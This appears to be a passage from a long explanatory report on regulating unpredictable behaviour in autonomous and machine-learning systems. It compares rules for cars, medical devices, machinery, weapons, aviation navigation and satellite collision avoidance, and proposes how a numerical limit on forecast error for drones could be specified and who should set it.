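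ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how AI could be used despite that advice. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. For the second, they need additional methods to show that the component has the required properties. For the third, no known set of methods is enough. The report also separates AI that carries out a safety function from AI that helps engineers design one, because an engineer can check a design before anyone relies on it.

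A small, frozen network with five inputs might belong in the first or second class, depending on what engineers can prove about it. A large network that recognises people is harder to classify. The report gives only guidance, which a planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn into requirements.

### Self-evolving machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, explicitly covers control systems that learn (those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour") and those designed for some degree of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

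If a warehouse robot learns faster routes between shelves, its manufacturer has to define the robot's area and task and show that learning cannot take it beyond them, but does not have to predict the routes it will learn. The risk assessment must also cover hazards from the ways the manufacturer intends the robot's behaviour to evolve. A trusted boundary monitor, like the one for the drone's fence, would be useful evidence.

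The regulation also requires such machines, where relevant, to communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way that operators can understand. This is the clearest demand for legible behaviour in any of the binding rules discussed here, but it sets no minimum warning time. Whether a robot flashed an arrow half a second or three seconds before turning, it would have communicated a plan.

If machine learning performs a safety function and its behaviour is self-evolving, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers and regulators could dispute whether the rule covers a network that engineers trained and then froze, since its behaviour was learned but will not change in the factory.

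### Locked algorithms in medical devices

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. This definition combines ideal determinism with a frozen model, although a system can have either without the other.

The FDA's main concern was change. A company normally needs new clearance for a modification that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future modifications in advance. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, asks for three things:

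- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the protocol controls them

Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new machines if the updated software still finds at least 92% of strokes in an independent test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could not use the plan to start detecting tumours, because that would be a different intended use.

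This limits how the device may change from one version to the next, using thresholds that the company proposes and the FDA reviews. It doesn't directly limit how the two versions' answers may differ for an individual patient. For example, the old and new networks could both find 92% of strokes but miss different patients.

The FDA does set numerical limits on individual errors for one type of device, continuous glucose monitors that feed automated insulin pumps, in section 862.1355 of its regulations. For readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, the company must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% are within 15% of a blood measurement, and that more than 99% are within 40%. If a blood sample measures 120, those ranges are 102 to 138 and 72 to 168. The monitor must never read below 70 when the blood value is above 180, because the pump could then withhold insulin from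 someone who needs it.

These rules require bounded predictability, with a stated range, probability and level of confidence. They work because there is one number to measure and an accepted way to check it. They cover the sensor, but not every decision a pump's software makes from the sensor's readings.

### Weapons and the commander's intent

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. If machine learning changes how the system operates, testers must test it again. Many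 autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search 50 square kilometres for enemy radars over two hours. The commander may not know which radar it will attack or when within those limits. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else is in the area. If a hospital there has a similar-looking transmitter on its roof, the weapon could attack it without leaving the search area. The directive requires judgement about such cases and does not set an error rate.

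In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of other uses. Its reasons are partly legal. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, which is difficult for someone who cannot foresee what the weapon will strike.

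The ICRC's test is about effects, so it would not exclude a missile merely because its exact flight path varied. But the test's strictness depends mostly on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, and the ICRC sets no numerical threshold. Governments that oppose a new treaty, including the United States, have argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helps to explain why people disagree about whether a weapon is predictable. A weapon is technically predictable if it performs as well in service as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A weapon that identified radars correctly in 95% of tests and 95% of real missions would be technically predictable, even if its operator could not predict which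 radar it would attack next. Michel treats understandability separately, because an operator who knows how often a system fails may not know when to distrust it.

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Their current mandate, which runs to the end of 2026, is to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it should be binding. The drafts have centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks had produced no treaty by early October 2026, and the member states are due to decide the next step at a conference in November.

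### Whether any rule sets a general tolerance

None of these rules sets a general limit on unpredictable behaviour, but several set limits for a single function whose result engineers can measure. The FDA's glucose rules limit measurement errors, UN Regulation No. 157 defines when a car must avoid a vehicle cutting in, and a nuclear plant's accident analysis fixes how late a shutdown signal may be. The failure rates in IEC 61508 and the EU's target for road deaths apply more widely, but they limit dangerous failures and harm rather than unpredictable behaviour.

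The table compares the main rules. "Local" means that the manufacturer, operator or authority sets the limit for a particular system.

| Rule | Main property demanded | Evidence accepted | Limit on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Acceptable risk from malfunctions | Hazard ratings, controlled design, tests | Local |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Acceptable risk, including without a fault | Scenario tests, data, safety case | Local |
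| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety of a careful driver | Safety case, audits, tests, monitoring | None in general |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safety of a careful driver | To follow from the statement of principles | None in the Act |
| NRC guidance on protection systems | Repeatable output, bounded timing | Timing analysis, design review, tests | Local time limits |
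| IEC 61508 | Acceptable risk | Failure calculations, recommended methods | Local |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Bounded behaviour, some human understanding | Risk assessment, outside assessment for some learning systems | Local task and space |
| FDA change control plans | Bounded change between versions | Approved protocol and performance tests | Local; fixed figures for glucose monitors |
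| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement, bounded time and area | Realistic testing, senior review | Local |
| ICRC position (not law) | Effects that people can understand and predict | Not specified | "Sufficiently", with no figure |

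## How a limit on unpredictability could be set

A regulator who wanted a general limit on unpredictable behaviour could start from numerical limits that aviation authorities and satellite operators already use. One restricts how far an aircraft may depart from its declared path, and the others restrict harm or the chance of a collision.

| Number in use | Typical value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
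| Required Navigation Performance | Within 1 nautical mile of the route for 95% of flight time | Departure from a declared path |
| Catastrophic failure target | About one per billion flight hours for each type of failure | Harm from failures |
| Aircraft separation target | Five fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension | Harm from collisions |
| Satellite manoeuvre threshold | 1 in 10,000 for each close approach | Chance of a collision |

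### Required Navigation Performance

Required Navigation Performance (RNP) sets how closely an aircraft must follow its route. The FAA's *Section 2. Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, part of a manual for pilots, lists the standard levels. On an RNP 1 route, an aircraft must stay within 1 nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) of the centreline for at least 95% of the flight time. The limit is 4 or 10 nautical miles on many ocean routes, and typically 0.3 nautical miles on the final approach to a runway.

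The FAA's *AC 90-105A*, which is guidance for aircraft operators, divides the total deviation into three parts:

- path definition error, the difference between the path stored in the aircraft's database and the intended one
- navigation system error, the difference between the aircraft's true position and the position its equipment calculates
- flight technical error, the distance that the pilot or autopilot lets the calculated position drift from the path

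The FAA treats the first as zero because operators check their databases. The other two can add up or partly cancel. Suppose an aircraft is 0.3 miles to the right of its calculated position, and the autopilot has let the calculated position drift 0.4 miles to the right of the path. The aircraft is then 0.7 miles off the path. If the drift had been to the left, the aircraft would be only 0.1 miles off.

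A 95% limit does not restrict how large the errors can be the other 5% of the time. An aircraft that spent 57 minutes of every hour on the centreline and three minutes 10 miles to one side would meet it. RNP therefore also requires the aircraft's equipment to monitor its own performance and warn the crew when it cannot guarantee the required accuracy. RNAV 1, an otherwise similar standard, lacks this requirement. On an RNP 1 route, the crew must get a warning if the chance of being more than 2 miles off the path exceeds 1 in 100,000. The equipment does not have to check the steering automatically, because the crew can watch a display of their distance from the path.

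ICAO's *Performance-based Navigation (PBN) Manual* (2013) tells controllers to increase the separation around an aircraft when they are warned that it can no longer navigate as accurately as required. Because controllers can rely on these warnings, they can let aircraft fly closer together the rest of the time. Better navigation allowed planners to place some routes across the northern Pacific 50 nautical miles apart, closer than before.

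Two aircraft can comply with RNP and still take visibly different paths through the same turn, because different flight computers calculate turns differently. ICAO warns that controllers sometimes wrongly expect aircraft with the same approval to follow exactly the same track. When a route needs repeatable turns, its designers can specify the radius.

RNP limits the deviation from a declared path but does not set how early the crew must declare it. A drone that chose a new path every second and followed each one perfectly would have almost no deviation, yet a controller could not forecast its position a minute ahead. Airliners rarely cause this problem because their crews normally need a controller's permission to change route. A limit for autonomous aircraft would therefore need a minimum notice period for path changes. RNP also has no vertical equivalent, so a regulator would need a separate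 limit for unexpected climbs and descents.

### The one-in-a-billion target

The FAA's 2024 guidance on airliner systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, calls for each catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is an outcome such as losing all control of the elevators, whatever combination of faults causes it. The average covers every flight hour of every aircraft of that type.

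The limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition dates from the Concorde programme. The usual derivation starts from accident records of the time, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

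The FAA stresses that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting it in a calculation is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. Less serious failures may occur more often, about once in 10 million hours for "hazardous" conditions and once in 100,000 hours for "major" ones.

None of these figures restricts which path an aircraft takes. A drone could fly a different route every day and still meet them all, provided that none of the routes was dangerous. But a regulator could apply the same sliding scale to unpredictable behavior. It could allow surprising turns that would only make a controller busier to happen more often than those that might cause a collision.

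### Separation and satellite thresholds

Air route planners commonly space routes to meet an ICAO target of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension (side to side, along the route and vertical). They estimate the collision risk from the amount of traffic, the spacing and how far aircraft stray. If aircraft stray further, planners can still meet the target by moving the routes further apart. The target therefore allows any amount of error in predicting an aircraft's position, as long as there is enough space between routes.

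Satellite operators calculate the probability that a satellite will collide with another object, and they move the satellite if that probability is too high. NASA commonly uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and SpaceX moves its satellites at much lower probabilities. The calculation includes the error in the objects' predicted positions, but a larger error does not always produce a higher probability.

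Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres come within r = 10 metres, and forecasters expect them to pass m = 500 metres apart. If the forecast has a standard deviation of σ in each of the two directions that matter, the probability of a collision is roughly

(r²/2σ²) × e^(−m²/2σ²).

| Forecast error σ | Calculated chance of collision | Move at a threshold of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
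| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | No |
| 500 m | 1 in 8,200 | Yes |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 500,000 | No |

If the forecast error is 100 metres, the operator can be confident that the satellites will miss each other. If the error is 5 kilometres, the calculated probability of a collision is also low, but because the satellites could be almost anywhere, an effect specialists call probability dilution. An operator who relied only on the probability threshold would not move the satellite in either case. A limit on the calculated chance of harm therefore cannot replace a limit on forecast error, and may even be easier to meet with worse forecasts.

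### What a behavioural limit has to specify

The requirement "the drone must be predictable" is too vague to test. A usable limit needs at least seven parts. The table gives them for an invented drone, with figures that are not taken from any existing rule.

| Part | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Who makes the forecast? | An air traffic controller |
| Information | What does the observer know? | The drone's radar position and declared route |
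| Variable | What does the observer forecast? | Horizontal position |
| Horizon | How far ahead? | 60 seconds |
| Tolerance | How wrong may the forecast be? | 200 metres |
| Probability | How often must it be within the tolerance? | In 99.9% of encounters with other aircraft |
| Operating conditions | Where and when does the limit apply? | Below 120 metres, in winds of up to 10 metres per second |

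If x is the drone's actual position after 60 seconds and x̂ is the controller's forecast, the limit requires that

P( ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ 200 m ) ≥ 0.999

for encounters in the stated conditions.

Changing one part of the limit can make it meaningless. If the observer were an engineer with the drone's software and all its sensor data, almost any deterministic drone would pass. If the horizon were 10 seconds, a drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second would always pass, because it could travel at most 150 metres. The controller could forecast that it would stay where it was and still be within the 200-metre tolerance. Over 60 seconds the drone could travel 900 metres, so the tolerance becomes a real restriction.

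The regulator can work out the horizon from what the observer has to do. Suppose a controller needs 15 seconds to notice a conflict and another 15 to instruct the other pilot, whose aircraft then needs 30 seconds to get clear. The forecast must then reach at least 60 seconds ahead. The regulator can work out the tolerance from the spacing between aircraft. If controllers keep other aircraft 500 metres from the drone's forecast position, an error of 200 metres still leaves at least 300 metres between them and the drone.

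The manufacturer can meet such a limit by making the drone's choices more regular or by having the drone transmit its intended route earlier, which improves the forecast without changing how the drone flies.

### When the forecast is wrong

With a probability of 99.9% and 1,000 drone encounters a day, the controller's forecast will still be wrong by more than 200 metres about once a day. Whoever sets the limit therefore also has to specify what happens when the forecast is wrong by that much.

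One answer, suggested by RNP, is to warn the controller and then increase separation. The drone could compare its position with its declared route, alert the controller as soon as it expected to be more than 200 metres off, and hover until the controller had moved other aircraft away. Suppose one in 50 of the wrong forecasts involves a drone heading towards another aircraft, which would be about seven a year. If the warning arrived in time on 99% of those occasions, it would be late or missing about once every 14 years. This assumes that warnings are as reliable on those occasions as on others, which would be false if a radio fault both sent the drone off course and blocked the warning.

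To give such warnings, the drone must be able to recognise that something is wrong. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a machine carry two models. A "self model" describes how its parts should behave, and a "safety model" contains the assumptions on which the machine was approved. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the machine can conclude that the sensor has failed and then check whether it is still within its approved limits. The machine detects when it is leaving the conditions it was approved for, so that it can act to stop the problem getting worse, but it doesn't approve itself for new conditions.

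The example also allows the one wrong forecast a day to be wrong by any amount. A regulator might therefore add a second tier, such as an error of no more than 500 metres in 99.999% of encounters. At 1,000 encounters a day, a larger error would then occur about once every 100 days.

The wrong forecasts could also cluster. If they all happened on the windiest day in every 20, controllers would face about 20 that day, or one in every 50 encounters, and none on the other days. The regulator could prevent this by requiring 99.9% of forecasts to be correct on calm days and on windy days separately.

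### Measuring unpredictability by entropy or forecast error

The drone example measures unpredictability by forecast error, in metres. Another candidate is entropy, which information theorists use to measure uncertainty about an outcome. If a system's possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A drone that always turns right has an entropy of zero. One that turns left or right with equal probability has 1 bit, and one that picks one of four manoeuvres with equal probability has 2 bits.

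Entropy depends on what the observer knows, so it can express functional determinism as a number. For the drone with the ±0.01° switching point, entropy is zero if the observer knows the exact bearing, and about 1 bit if the observer knows only that the obstacle is roughly dead ahead.

Entropy doesn't depend on how much the actions differ. A drone that picks at random between two paths 5 metres apart has the same entropy as one that picks between two paths 500 metres apart, although only the second is likely to trouble a controller. A regulator could use entropy for choices such as left or right, but would need another measure for distances.

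Average forecast error can hide rare large errors, which is why the example uses a percentage of encounters instead. Forecast error is also measured from a single forecast point. Suppose a drone passes a tower 300 metres to the left or right, with equal probability. A controller who forecasts the midpoint will be wrong by 300 metres every time, even though the drone always flies in one of two narrow corridors. If the controller can keep both corridors clear, the drone is predictable enough. A regulator could therefore limit the total area that the controller has to keep clear, instead of the distance from one forecast point.

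### Proposals for setting the limit

Neidhoefer and colleagues wanted future assessments to measure how deterministic a system is, considering both its behaviour and its intended function. They did not say how, but their simulations suggest a method. Engineers could run the same encounter 1,000 times, varying the drone's starting position by less than a controller's radar can detect, and measure how widely its positions after 60 seconds differ between runs. A regulator might accept a wide spread from a drone that inspects a remote pylon, but not from one that crosses the approach to an airport.

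Dynamic certification would replace a single approval with a list of permitted combinations of use and context, which designers and regulators revise as they learn more. Engineers first test the system with mathematical models and laboratory trials, then put it in difficult real situations under close supervision, and finally allow it into monitored service. They can return to an earlier stage if the results surprise them.

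Suppose a delivery drone lands wherever it is when it loses its radio link, and might come down on a delivery robot. Engineers could calculate the chance of this for different rates of signal loss, then permit flights only in suburbs where the measured rate is low enough. In a city centre with a poor signal, they might permit flights only between rooftops that are safe to land on. A regulator could set a forecast limit for each combination of system and operating area in the same way. But someone must still choose what counts as low enough, and people in the trial areas face the risk before anyone knows how large it is.

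In *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, a 2022 blog post for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Simon Smith pictures the problem as a pyramid. At the top is a system about which everything is certain, including how it behaves in all conditions, which has been tested, and who is liable. Regulators have found this unachievable for complex software, so they set the limit lower down, at a level of risk that industry can realistically meet.

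A system that meets the threshold at first can later fall below it. Accidents may reveal a hidden fault, or the owner may use the system somewhere new or connect it to other systems. Smith gives the example of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. US records list 56,000 incidents with these pumps between 2005 and 2009, including injuries and deaths. The FDA responded by suggesting further software checks and explicit safety cases, and by consulting manufacturers earlier in the design process.

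The pyramid helps explain why approval cannot be permanent, but it combines predictability, shown by its height, with acceptable risk, shown by the line across it. A regulator would have to measure the two separately, because a system can be predictable and still unacceptably risky, like the drone that always turns left into oncoming traffic.

Instead of choosing an absolute number, a regulator could require that controllers' forecast errors be no larger for drones than for piloted aircraft in the same situations. This is practical because controllers can measure both, but human performance is sometimes a low standard. In the European radar data, pilots followed fewer than a third of TCAS "climb" and "descend" advisories in the way TCAS's designers expected. A drone that followed 60% would do better than the pilots but still fail to respond as expected in four cases out of ten. Identical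 drones might also all make the same unexpected choice in the same storm, while human pilots would probably make different choices from one another.

The closest recent proposal is Shinde and colleagues' 2026 predictability rating, but it lets each company choose the number.

### Whether a limit on risk is enough

Some people would object to all these proposals because they see no reason to limit how surprising a vehicle is if it rarely hurts anyone. Others argue that even when accident rates are equal, people need to be able to predict what a vehicle will do so that they can coordinate with it, supervise it and hold someone accountable for it.

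Two hypothetical delivery vans make the disagreement easier to judge. Each causes one injury crash per million kilometres. A driver behind van A can predict where it will be in three seconds to within 2 metres in 99% of cases. For van B, the margin is 10 metres, because B often brakes for things that other drivers have not noticed. Other drivers run into B more often, but B hits fewer pedestrians, so the two vans have the same injury crash rate.

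Someone who cares only about risk would treat the vans alike, and could argue that a separate limit on unpredictability might lead to more crashes. Suppose B could become as predictable as A only by braking later for a half-hidden pedestrian, and this raised its crash rate to 1.2 per million kilometres. The limit would then cause 20 additional injury crashes over 100 million kilometres. Any harm caused by surprise is already included in B's crash rate, so a separate limit would count it twice.

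The coordination argument is that B's record depends partly on other people. Drivers who have learned to leave more room behind B keep its crash rate down, but the crash rate does not include their delay and effort. The record may also come from a time when B was rare. If vehicles meet at random, only one meeting in 10,000 is between two B vans when B makes up 1% of traffic, but nine in 100 are when its share rises to 30%. A record from the small fleet would therefore contain almost no evidence of how two B vans behave when they surprise each other. Regulators could keep measuring the crash rate as the fleet grew, but they would discover the problem only after people had been hurt.

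The supervision argument concerns faults that have not happened yet, which past crash rates do not reflect. If an update introduces a fault, B's remote supervisor will probably notice it later than A's, because large departures from the forecast are normal for B. A manufacturer could reply that software inside the van has access to the planned path and can detect a steering fault faster than any person, but this would not help if the plan itself was wrong.

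Accountability is a weaker argument for a separate limit. If B's maker has never stated what the van will do, it can describe almost any manoeuvre as normal after a crash. If the maker had declared a range of behaviour, investigators could check whether the manoeuvre fell within it. But a complete recording would show them why the van braked, and a law could make the maker pay for the crash whether or not the manoeuvre was normal. Regulators could therefore achieve most of this accountability without limiting unpredictability.

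Neidhoefer and colleagues prefer a drone that behaves consistently to one that swerves twice. This doesn't settle the dispute, because they expect the double swerve to be less safe and less efficient as well as more confusing. If they are right, a limit on risk alone would already count against the double swerve.

Even someone who cares only about risk has reason to measure forecast error, because claims about it can be tested with much less data. By the 3/p rule, a company would need three million kilometres without an injury crash to support a claim of fewer than one per million kilometres. To support a claim that at least 99.9% of forecasts are accurate, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a wrong forecast, or three days of operation for the drones in the earlier example. Forecast error could therefore serve as an early warning of crashes. It would have given a false warning for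 vans A and B, however, so researchers would first have to show that vehicles with larger errors go on to have more crashes.

Much of the dispute is about what to count as harm. If regulators count near misses, delays and hard braking by other drivers as well as crashes, van B no longer looks equal to van A, and a limit on total harm might be enough. If they count only crashes, they have more reason to add a limit on surprise. The case for a separate limit also depends on whether anyone has to act on a forecast of what the system will do. A pilot who meets a drone has to, but nobody needs to forecast the path of a robot that works alone behind a locked fence.

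### Who chooses the number, and who bears the risk

Engineers can calculate that a 99.9% limit will result in one wrong forecast a day, and a 99.99% limit in one every ten days. They can also estimate how much the stricter limit would slow deliveries. But they cannot calculate which limit is acceptable, because that depends on how much weight to give each person's safety, time and money.

For changes to air routes, ICAO recommends a planning team that includes controllers, pilots, airlines, the military, equipment specialists and the aviation authority. The team has to settle safety criteria at the start, and the regulator may supply them. A similar group that also included people who live under the routes could set a limit for drones. The controllers and pilots could say how much warning they need, the manufacturer could say what the drone can achieve, and the regulator would have to make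 the final decision and defend it publicly. A manufacturer choosing alone would have an incentive to pick a limit its product already met.

Any limit leaves some risk. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification is a legal finding that a system is safe enough and that the risk of using it is acceptable, not a guarantee that it is safe. Smith says that the public, employees and society accept the residual risk once a system enters service. In practice, many of them never choose to accept it. For example, a helicopter pilot who meets a delivery drone may not know that the limit exists.

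The people who benefit from the drone are often not the ones in danger. A careless pilot shares the risk with everyone else on board, but nobody is aboard the drone. A collision could kill the helicopter's crew, while the drone's operator would lose only a machine. Compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which the operator pays even if it was not at fault, would move the financial cost to the operator and encourage it to prevent surprises, but the crew would still bear the physical risk.

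An average can also hide who faces the most risk. If 30% of the drones' encounters are with helicopters from one air ambulance base, its crews would face about 110 of the 365 wrong forecasts each year, even though the drones would still meet the 99.9% limit. A regulator who considered this unfair could set a maximum for any single base or route, or require the drones to stay away from the base.
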